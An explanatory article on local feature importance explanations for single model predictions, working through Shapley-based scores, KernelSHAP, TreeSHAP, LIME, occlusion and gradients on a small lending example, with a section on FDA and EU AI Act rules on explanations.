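# Local feature importance: explaining single model predictions and supporting human judgement

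## What is a local feature importance explanation?

A local feature importance explanation gives each input to a machine learning model a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 70 per cent, the explanation might assign most of that figure to a missed payment and a smaller part to high debt. Developers show these numbers to loan officers, doctors, analysts and members of the public, hoping to help them better judge when to follow the model and when to overrule it.

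A model is any rule that takes a list of inputs and returns a prediction. Usually a computer has fitted the rule to past cases, and it may contain millions of terms that nobody can read. The inputs are called features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review, or a patch of an X-ray image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the model as a function f that turns an input x with d features into one number, f(x), and the explanation as a list of d numbers that divide the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. Researchers call each number an attribution or an importance score. When a model chooses among several answers, f is its output for one of them, so the same scan has one set of importance scores for "pneumonia" and another for "healthy".

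"Local" means that the scores concern one case. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases, such as which features matter most across all of a bank's customers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists this difference of scope among the ways earlier surveys sort explanation methods. A feature's local and global importance can differ. For example, a past bankruptcy may rank very low globally because only one customer in a thousand has one, but still decide that customer's case. Importance scores are only one kind of local explanation. A lender could instead show the applicant similar past cases, or the smallest change that would have turned a refusal into an approval.

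The display depends on the type of data. For a table of facts about a person, it is usually a bar chart with one bar per feature and the longest bars at the top. The direction of each bar shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. For text, the software shades the words. In a restaurant review that a model rates as positive, "lovely" might appear in deep green and "cold" in pale red. For images, the software lays a heatmap over the picture, with warm colours on the regions that counted most, because single pixels mean little to people. Heatmaps and shaded words often come without numbers, and many displays leave out what the case is being compared with. A small example shows why that comparison matters so much.

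### A lending model

Take a lender whose model computes the risk of default, in per cent, as

risk = 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

where a is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and b is 1 if the applicant has high debt; otherwise each is 0. The applicant at the desk has both, so the risk is 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70. The population of applicants looks like this:

| Missed payment | High debt | Share of population | Predicted risk |
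|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50% | 10% |
| no | yes | 30% | 20% |
| yes | yes | 20% | 70% |
| yes | no | 0% | 30% |

The average prediction over this population is 25. Everyone in it who has missed a payment also has high debt, though the model will still return 30 for an input with a missed payment but no high debt.

The last term of the formula, 30ab, causes the trouble, so leave it out for a moment. What remains is a linear model: each feature adds its own amount, whatever the value of the other. The natural score for a feature is then its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average,

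score = coefficient × (applicant's value − average value).

One applicant in five has missed a payment, so the average of a is 0.2 and the missed payment scores 20 × (1 − 0.2) = 16. Half the applicants have high debt, so high debt scores 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. The shortened model predicts a risk of 40 for this applicant and an average of 19 for the population, and the two scores add up to the difference, 21. This property, that the scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction for the comparison, is called completeness.

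Even in this easy case, a feature's score is not the same as its coefficient. An applicant who has never missed a payment gets 20 × (0 − 0.2) = −4 for that feature, a small credit for being better than average. If everyone in the population had missed a payment, the average would be 1 and everyone's score would be 0, though the coefficient would still be 20. The score depends on how the applicant differs from a reference, also called a baseline, so a different reference gives different scores. Sarpong and Commey list common choices, including an input of all zeros, the population mean, cases drawn from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy of the image.

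With the 30ab term restored, the applicant's risk is 70. The reference is an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 10, so there are 60 points to explain. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the risk from 10 to 30, and the high debt then raises it to 70. The missed payment gets 20 points and the debt gets 40. If the debt is added first, it gets only 10 points and the missed payment gets 50. Both divisions satisfy completeness, but the order determines which feature gets more points. Removing each feature separately from the applicant with both problems does not resolve this, because the risk falls by 50 without the missed payment and by 40 without the debt, which adds up to 90 points when there are only 60 to divide.

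The 30 points come from an interaction between the two features, so they belong to neither alone. Using the whole population as the reference changes the figures but does not solve the problem. The applicant's prediction is now 45 points above the average of 25. The two single-feature terms account for 16 and 5 of those points, as before, and the interaction accounts for the other 24. The scores are 40 and 5 if the missed payment is credited with the interaction, or 16 and 29 if the debt is. "Average" is also ambiguous now, because the formula returns 22 for the average values of a and b, while the average prediction is 25. In the linear model, both were 19.

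The formula doesn't determine which of these divisions to use, so each method needs its own rule. Many methods start from a value function, which specifies what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Those built on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, then average each feature's effect on that output over the orders in which the features could be added. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them along with the scores. Anyone can confirm by hand that the scores depend on the rule when a model has two features and four terms, but a loan officer looking at a bar chart for a model with three hundred features can't, because the chart looks equally definite whichever rule produced it.

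### Three readings of a score

Suppose the officer sees a long bar next to "missed payment". The most modest reading is only about the model. It says that this input moved the output by about this much compared with a particular reference. In the lending example, anyone with the formula can test this claim, because changing a from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 70 to 20. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Some methods produce explanations that are not accurate even on this modest reading.

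The bar is not evidence that missed payments lead to default, or that an applicant who catches up on payments becomes a safer customer. Perhaps people who lose their jobs first miss a payment and later default. The missed payment would then be an excellent predictor, but catching up would not restore the job. According to Sarpong and Commey, most methods compute associations relative to the chosen reference, and these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which rarely hold. Paterakis and colleagues describe how people come to mistake associations for causes when one group hands a model over to another. Engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have supplied a transparent rationale. The road-safety managers or clinicians who receive it want to know what would happen if they intervened, which they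 cannot learn from the list.

The officer has a different problem, which is deciding whether to follow this particular prediction. Suppose ten applicants all have a missed payment and high debt, and the model gives each of them a risk of 70 and the same feature importance scores. If the model is well calibrated, about seven will default and three will repay. The officer can't use the scores to work out which three, because they are identical for all ten applicants. To do better, the officer needs information that the model lacks, for example that one of the missed payments was the bank's own booking error. The importance score is then somewhat useful, because it shows how much the prediction depends on the faulty entry.

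The main practical hope is that these explanations will help in cases like that one. Following a model when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. A person who avoids both shows appropriate reliance. An explanation does not guarantee appropriate reliance just because its scores are faithful or the user finds it convincing.

### Why regulators ask for explanations

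In the United States, explanation helps determine whether some medical software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which Faruq and Deoras (2026) set out for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. This last condition is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Faruq and Deoras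 divide the resulting errors into following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt came.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance published in January, the FDA explains how it interprets the four conditions. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency's recommendations for the condition on independent review include a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, a description of the data and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected input values for the patient. Importance scores are not among these recommendations. The closest the FDA comes is a remark that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to their patient. Its examples are matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline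 and comparing them with a reference database.

In *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer expects that it will be harder for "black box" models to qualify as non-device software without explainability features. That is a reasonable inference, though the guidance is not binding and developers may meet the condition in other ways. Software that analyses medical images remains a device no matter how good its explanations are, so adding a heatmap to a scan would not exempt it.

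In the European Union, the demand comes from the AI Act and falls mainly on systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires developers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Neither article prescribes a technique, but the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the ways to comply with Article 13.

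Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The consumer organisation BEUC, which had called for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. Importance scores could supply part of such an explanation, but a refused loan applicant would not learn from them how much risk the lender accepts or what the loan officer added to the model's output.

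As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not yet bind lenders. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, which include judging individuals' creditworthiness. In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for products and safety components that fall under Annex I. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

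It is doubtful whether a refused borrower could invoke Article 86 today. On paper the right to an explanation already exists, because Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act and the general starting date in Article 113, as amended, is still 2 August 2026 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But the right covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the legislators postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Systems already on the market before the postponed date will also generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

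## How are Shapley-based scores computed?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its players when some of them earn more together than alone. Each player's share, the Shapley value, is the average amount the player adds on joining the group, over every order in which the players could join. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

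In the lending example, the reference is an applicant with neither problem. The missed payment adds 20 points in one order and 50 in the other, so its score is (20 + 50) / 2 = 35. High debt adds 40 and 10 in those same orders, so its score is (40 + 10) / 2 = 25, and the two scores sum to 60.

With more features it is easier to sum over sets of features than over orders. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the value function's output for a set S of known features. The score of feature i is

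φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the set. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! orders, the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, and all the features together in d! orders. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, a feature comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third. In the remaining third it follows exactly one of the other two, which gives each of those sets a weight of 1/6.

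### Why this rule and no other

Shapley derived the formula from requirements that a fair division should meet, known as axioms. In their usual modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. This is completeness under its older name.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
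- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

No other formula satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which splits the value function into simple games, each with a nonzero value only when every member of some set is present. In the lending model, 20 of the applicant's 60 points require only the missed payment, 10 require only the debt and 30 require both. The debt is a dummy in the 20-point game, so efficiency gives all 20 points to the missed payment. The debt gets the 10 points in the same way. In the 30-point game the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them 15 each. Additivity then yields 20 + 15 = 35 for the missed payment and 10 + 15 = 25 for the debt. Any value function on d features can be split this way into 2ᵈ − 1 simple games, so the same steps always lead to a single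 division.

Shapley's rule therefore splits the 30 interaction points equally. People seem to find this natural, at least in an easy case. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online workers a diagram in which fever and cough together raised a person's disease risk from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split. But in that diagram neither symptom had any effect without the other, so there was little reason to favour one of them.

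Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object that an equal split is wrong when one feature has to change before the interaction can begin. They cut each feature's change into small steps and vary the order of the steps instead of the order of whole features. On a set of German credit applications, this altered the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases. The method would change nothing in the lending example, because 30ab is a plain product and so is symmetric in a and b.

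### From games to models

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko first applied the rule to single predictions, in work that began before 2010. According to Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague started by retraining the model on every possible subset of features, so that v(S) came from a model trained only on the features in S. Later they kept a single trained model and averaged its output over the features outside S, which they assumed to be independent and uniformly distributed. They also estimated the scores from a sample of feature orders, because listing every subset takes too long.

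The method became widely popular under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They observed that six existing methods all produce an explanation of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not. They then looked for scores with three properties. Local accuracy is completeness again. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values have all three.

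Sundararajan and Najmi found a gap in the argument. If a lender always adds the missed payment first, the scores are 20 and 40, and this rule has all three properties even though it isn't Shapley's. Restoring the symmetry axiom closes the gap. A larger difficulty is that the axioms govern only how to divide v, and someone must first choose v.

### Three value functions for one applicant

A player can stay at home, but a feature cannot leave a loan application. The lender's formula returns nothing until both a and b have values, so anyone who wants the output with "only the missed payment known" must put something in for the debt. Researchers mostly use one of these value functions:

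- Single-reference: fill in the unknown features from one fixed reference, such as an applicant with neither problem.
- Interventional: fill them in from random members of the population, whatever the known features are, and average the outputs.
- Conditional: average the outputs only over members of the population who share the applicant's known values.

The calculation at the start of this section used the single-reference function. The interventional function instead gives the population average, 25, when nothing is known. To find v when only the missed payment is known, we set a to 1 for everybody and leave their debts unchanged. Half of them have high debt, so the average is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50. When only the debt is known, we set b to 1 for everybody and leave their payment histories unchanged. One in five has missed a payment, so the average is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30. The missed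 payment adds 50 − 25 = 25 points if it comes first and 70 − 30 = 40 if it comes second, an average of 32.5. The debt adds 30 − 25 = 5 if it comes first and 70 − 50 = 20 if it comes second, an average of 12.5.

The conditional function averages predictions only over people who match the applicant on the features being considered. Everybody who has missed a payment also has high debt, so v for the missed payment alone is 70. Half the population has high debt, made up of 30 per cent with a predicted risk of 20 and 20 per cent with a risk of 70, so v for high debt alone is (0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 70) / 0.5 = 40. The missed payment adds 70 − 25 = 45 if it comes first and 70 − 40 = 30 if it comes second, for an average of 37.5. The debt adds 40 − 25 = 15 if it comes first and 70 − 70 = 0 if it comes second, for an average of 7.5.

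| | Single-reference | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| v, missed payment known | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| v, high debt known | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| v, both known | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Score of missed payment | 35 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Score of high debt | 25 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The interventional scores are also the average of the single-reference scores, using each member of the population as the reference in turn. The missed payment scores 35 against the half of the population with neither problem. It scores 50 against the 30 per cent with debt alone, because only the missed payment differs, and 0 against the 20 per cent with both problems. The average is 0.5 × 35 + 0.3 × 50 = 32.5, as before.

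All three columns are correct Shapley values for the same applicant and formula, but the debt's share of the explanation ranges from 25 points out of 60 to 7.5 out of 45.

### The dispute over unknown features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but computed the interventional one, which they presented as an approximation that assumes independent features. The two functions are the same when the features are independent. In most data the features are dependent, and researchers disagree about which function needs correcting.

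Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, try to make the computation match the definition. In their view, v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction for somebody who knows only the features in S, and the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest squared error. A loan officer who learns only that an applicant has missed a payment should expect a predicted risk of 70, because everyone in this population who has missed a payment has that predicted risk. The interventional figure of 50 is an average that includes people with a missed payment and no debt, who don't exist in this population.

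The conditional distributions are unknown in practice, so Aas and colleagues had to estimate them. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution, fitted a variant that keeps each feature's own distribution, or weighted the training cases by how close they were to the applicant on the known features. Weighting worked well only when few features were known, so they also tried combining it with the fitted distributions. In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their methods had lower error than ordinary SHAP estimates once the correlation between features passed 0.05. They measured error against the conditional Shapley values, so the result shows how quickly the two definitions diverge but can't show which of them gives the better explanation.

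Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the supposed approximation is correct and that trying to improve it is a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers entered into the program. Explaining the program means finding out how its output responds when one of those numbers changes. Entering a 1 for "missed payment" doesn't change the applicant's debts, so the other entries should keep their usual distribution. In causal inference, this is an intervention on the program's inputs, and calculating its effect doesn't require knowing how missed payments and debts cause one another in the world.

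Their main evidence is that conditioning can give points to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the lender drops debt from the formula, leaving risk = 10 + 20a. The average prediction is now 14 and the applicant's is 30, so there are 16 points to explain. Among people with high debt, 40 per cent have missed a payment, so the conditional function returns 10 + 20 × 0.4 = 18 when only the debt is known. The debt therefore adds 18 − 14 = 4 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 2. With the interventional function, its score is 0. In a more extreme example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal and the model uses only one of them, but conditioning gives each feature half the credit.

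This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. The conditional function still gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, while their single-reference scores were zero. They also found that conditioning on the raw data is fragile. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, such as weight or blood pressure, then once any one feature is known, the only matching record is the patient's own. Whichever feature comes first receives the whole score, so on average every feature gets the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the records was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but requires choosing how close they must be.

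Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem does not justify any particular set of scores, because there are many Shapley values to choose from. They prefer the single-reference function and prove a separate uniqueness result for it using two further axioms. One is that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not alter its score. The other is that when the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature must not lower its score. A lender can also choose a reference with the same age as the applicant, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

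Janzing and colleagues have the better case for a loan officer who wants to know what the program did with the entries on the form. A bar for debt would mislead that officer if the formula did not use debt. But the 2 points that conditional scores give debt would be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether debt carries information about the predictions, perhaps because it stands in for something else. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, reach a similar view by comparing three possible meanings of a zero score: the prediction function does not depend on the feature, the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the others, or changing the feature in the world would have no effect. They treat these as different scientific questions rather than rival estimates of one quantity. Other critics, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance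 measures* (2020), doubt that the game-theoretic framing suits explanation outside a few narrow settings.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each feature can be known or unknown, so d features form 2ᵈ sets, and the formula uses v for every set. Two features form 4 sets, ten form 1,024 and twenty form about a million. A lender's model with three hundred features would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Each v is also an average over many cases, so computing it takes many runs of the model. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten features, and Sarpong and Commey put it at about twenty.

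The simplest remedy is to sample orders. To estimate interventional scores, the software draws a random member of the population and a random order of the features. It replaces that person's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time in that order, and credits each change in the output to the feature it just changed. Suppose it draws somebody with neither problem and the order "debt, missed payment". The output goes from 10 to 20 to 70, so the debt gets 10 and the missed payment gets 50. The software repeats this many times and averages the results for each feature.

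The estimate is right on average, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. In the lending example, a single draw gives the missed payment 0, 20 or 50 points, with a standard deviation of about 20. After 100 draws, the typical error in the missed payment's score is about 2 points, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 10,000 draws.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, fits all the scores at once. It needs nothing from the model except its outputs, and it works like this:

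1. Choose a collection of sets of features, and write each as a row of ones (known) and zeros (unknown).
2. Compute v for each set, normally with the interventional function: keep the applicant's values where the row has a one, fill in the rest from training cases and average the outputs.
3. Give each set S the weight (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ], where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.
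4. Find the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_d for which the sum φ₀ + Σφᵢ, taken over the known features, comes closest to v by weighted least squares.

The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, so in practice the software requires φ₀ to equal v(∅) and the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅). Among the other sets, very small and very large ones get the most weight because they show most clearly how a feature affects the prediction on its own or how the prediction changes without it. With ten features, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five.

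In the lending example, φ₀ is 25 and the two scores must sum to 45. That leaves two sets to fit, which have equal weights. For the missed payment alone, v is 50, so the fit is off by 25 − φₐ. For the debt alone, v is 30, so the fit is off by 5 − φ_b. Because φ_b = 45 − φₐ, the fit minimises (25 − φₐ)² + (φₐ − 40)². This is smallest halfway between 25 and 40, at φₐ = 32.5, which leaves 12.5 for the debt. These are the interventional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the weights always produce the Shapley values when the fit includes every set.

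With many features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of sets, so its scores are estimates too. Lundberg and Lee compared it with sampling orders on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of a hundred. KernelSHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model. Aas and colleagues point out that most of the regression's matrix algebra depends only on the choice of sets, so a bank with many applicants can do it once and reuse the result for all of them.

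### TreeSHAP

Software can compute exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees without listing every set of features. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in leaves, each of which gives a prediction. Lenders and hospitals often use packages such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. The lending model can be written as a single tree that checks first for a missed payment and then for high debt. Its four leaves give predictions of 10, 20, 30 and 70.

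TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, normally uses its own value function, called path-dependent. It follows the applicant's value when a split uses a known feature, but when the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. In the lending tree, 80 per cent of people take the "no missed payment" branch, and 37.5 per cent of them have high debt. Everybody on the "missed payment" branch has high debt.

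A leaf's contribution to v(S) is then its prediction multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path. The factor for a known feature is 1 if the applicant's answer leads towards the leaf and 0 if it doesn't. The factor for an unknown feature is the training share. Take the leaf for people with high debt and no missed payment, which predicts 20. With nothing known it contributes 20 × 0.8 × 0.375 = 6. With the debt known it contributes 20 × 0.8 × 1 = 16, and once the missed payment is known it contributes 0. The debt therefore adds 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 5 from this leaf. The missed payment takes away 6 or 16, so it scores −11. The other leaves work in the same way, and by additivity the scores for the whole tree are the sums:

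| Leaf | Prediction | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt | 70 | 56 | 0 |
| Missed payment, no high debt | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No missed payment, high debt | 20 | −11 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 2.5 |

TreeSHAP needs less computation because a leaf's contribution depends only on the features along its path. A tree ten questions deep involves at most ten features per leaf, even if the model has thousands. TreeSHAP also avoids listing every subset of those ten features, because the weight in Shapley's formula depends only on a set's size. As it moves down the tree, it keeps a running total for each size, updates the totals when a new feature appears, and reverses the update for one feature at a time to get that feature's score. For T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, and M features, the computation falls from order TL2ᴹ to order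 TLD². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

The scores of 42.5 and 2.5 match none of the earlier columns, and they depend on the order of the questions in the tree. If the debt question is at the top instead, every applicant gets the same prediction as before, but the path-dependent scores become 27.5 for the missed payment and 17.5 for the debt. (This example assumes that the lender drew both trees by hand, because software that grows trees from data would not usually keep a leaf with no training cases.) The order matters because the training shares at each split reflect the answers above it but not what is known below it. In the first tree, knowing about the missed payment leads to a branch where everybody is in debt, so v is 70, as in the conditional column. Knowing about the debt leaves the 80–20 split at the top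 unchanged, so v is 30, as in the interventional column. Aas and colleagues say that this method accounts for some but not all of the dependence between features, and they found that its estimates of conditional scores could be highly inaccurate.

TreeSHAP can also compute interventional scores, which are the same for both trees, by averaging over an explicit set of background cases. This takes more computation because the work grows with the number of background cases. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the standard Python package, shap, limits the background to 100 cases. If the lender drew 100 customers at random, the missed payment's score would typically differ from 32.5 by about 1.75 points.

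### Faster tree algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Path-dependent scores remain the most widely used kind for trees because they take little computation, according to Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. Earlier attempts to speed them up further had drawbacks. The algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* does part of the work once for all cases, which saves time when a bank has many applicants and shallow trees. But that part grows as 3 to the power of the depth, from 729 at depth 6 to about 43 million at depth 16. Linear TreeSHAP removed one factor of depth from the computation but was prone to rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reconstructs an unpublished first version of Linear TreeSHAP that was even less stable.

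Wettenstein and colleagues use an integral instead of keeping track of set sizes. Suppose every other feature is known with probability p. In the interventional version of the lending example, the missed payment adds 25 points when the debt is unknown and 40 when it is known, so on average it adds 25 + 15p. The average of this line as p runs from 0 to 1 is 32.5, which is the Shapley value. With more features, the line becomes a polynomial curve. Its average is the area under it, which a classical technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes from the curve's height at a few well-chosen points.

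An exact answer needs half as many points as there are distinct features on the longest path, rounded up, so eight points are enough for up to 16 features per path. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) also derives this rule. On deeper trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points still reduced the error to the rounding limit of the computer's number format, about one part in ten million.

They tested the algorithm on 12 XGBoost models. It ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the existing version for graphics processors. The speedup was larger for scores that report the interaction of two features separately, at 3.8 to 58 times on ordinary processors. The scores are still path-dependent, so redrawing a tree can change them. By May 2026, the XGBoost developers had accepted the version for ordinary processors for the release after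 3.2.0, and work on the graphics version continued. The shap package calls XGBoost's own routine for these models, so its users get the new algorithm with that release.

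## How do LIME, occlusion and gradient methods compute scores?

LIME fits a simple model, occlusion removes features one at a time and gradient methods measure slopes, instead of averaging over orders as Shapley values do. We can compare them on the same loan applicant as before. The predicted risk is 70 for this applicant and 10 for an applicant with neither problem, which leaves 60 points to explain.

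### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the model near one case with a weighted sum that people can read. This imitation is called a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the importance scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed the method to work with any model, because the software only has to send inputs and record outputs. It works like this:

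1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are present, such as the words of a review or the patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make altered copies by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or painting patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a number called the kernel width.
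5. Pick at most K parts and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

With two features there are only four possible copies. Let D² be the number of problems that the software has switched off, and set σ to about 1.2, so that each one halves the weight. The best fit is then −3.3 + 40a + 30b:

| Copy | Weight | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
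| Missed payment and high debt | 1 | 70 | 66.7 |
| Missed payment only | 0.5 | 30 | 36.7 |
| High debt only | 0.5 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 10 | −3.3 |

The missed payment scores 40 and the debt scores 30. Their sum is 70, 10 more than the difference to be explained, because the surrogate doesn't have to match the model's prediction for the applicant with both problems or for the copy with neither. The surrogate predicts a negative risk for the copy with neither problem, but that copy has a low weight, so the error has little effect on the fit.

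The kernel width matters most here. The scores fall to about 37 and 27 with σ at 2, and rise to about 49.5 and 39.5 with σ at 0.5. A narrow kernel fits the surrogate to the applicant's closest neighbours, where the interaction is at full strength for both features. KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with weights that guarantee Shapley values, and Sarpong and Commey note that LIME's usual weights do not. The limit K also matters, because if the lender's screen has room for only one feature, the missed payment still scores 40 points and the explanation omits the debt.

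Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one message, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. LIME works well here because single words are the right units for revealing the problem. It would do worse with a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour covers the whole image and no single patch accounts for the label.

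The surrogate may also fit badly if the model curves sharply near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring its error on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Two runs can also give different scores because the copies are a random sample. This is one reason to take seriously the warning in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) about uncertainty in LIME's results.

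### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

score = f(x) − f(x without the feature)

The applicant's missed payment scores 50 and the debt scores 40, which are the two falls in risk worked out at the start. The scores sum to 90 because both include the 30 interaction points.

When two features duplicate each other, occlusion makes the opposite error. Suppose the lender records missed payments in two fields, and the model adds 50 points if either field shows one. Erasing either field alone doesn't change the model's output, so both fields score 0, whereas Shapley's rule would give them 25 each. Occlusion is equivalent to Shapley's rule restricted to the orders in which a feature comes last. This makes it quick, since a model with 300 features needs only 301 runs.

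As with Shapley values, someone has to choose what replaces the removed feature. The scores of 50 and 40 come from setting it to 0. If the software draws the replacement from the whole population at random, the missed payment scores 40 and the debt 20. If it draws only from people who share the applicant's other feature, the missed payment scores 30, and the debt scores 0 because everybody with a missed payment also has high debt.

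For a photograph, the software slides a square across the picture and records how far the output falls at each position. The user also has to choose the square's size and colour. A large square hides several objects at once, and a small one may leave enough of an object for the model to recognise. A grey square also makes the picture unusual, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that altering pixels may lower the output simply because the network was not trained on such images.

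### Gradients

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. In a neural network, a single backward pass computes the gradients for all the inputs by applying the chain rule at each layer, from the output back to the input. This makes gradients practical for images with a million pixels, where occluding each pixel in turn would take a million runs of the model.

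The lending formula has a slope of 20 + 30b for the missed payment and 10 + 30a for the debt. The applicant has both problems, so a and b are both 1 and the slopes are 50 and 40. These slopes equal the occlusion scores because the formula is a straight line in each feature when the other is fixed.

On a curve, the two methods can give very different scores. Suppose another lender's model adds 10 points for each missed payment, up to a maximum of 30, and an applicant has missed five. One missed payment more or less would not change the risk, so the slope is 0, although the missed payments have added 30 points. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a basic defect of gradients and illustrate it with a small network whose output flattens in the same way.

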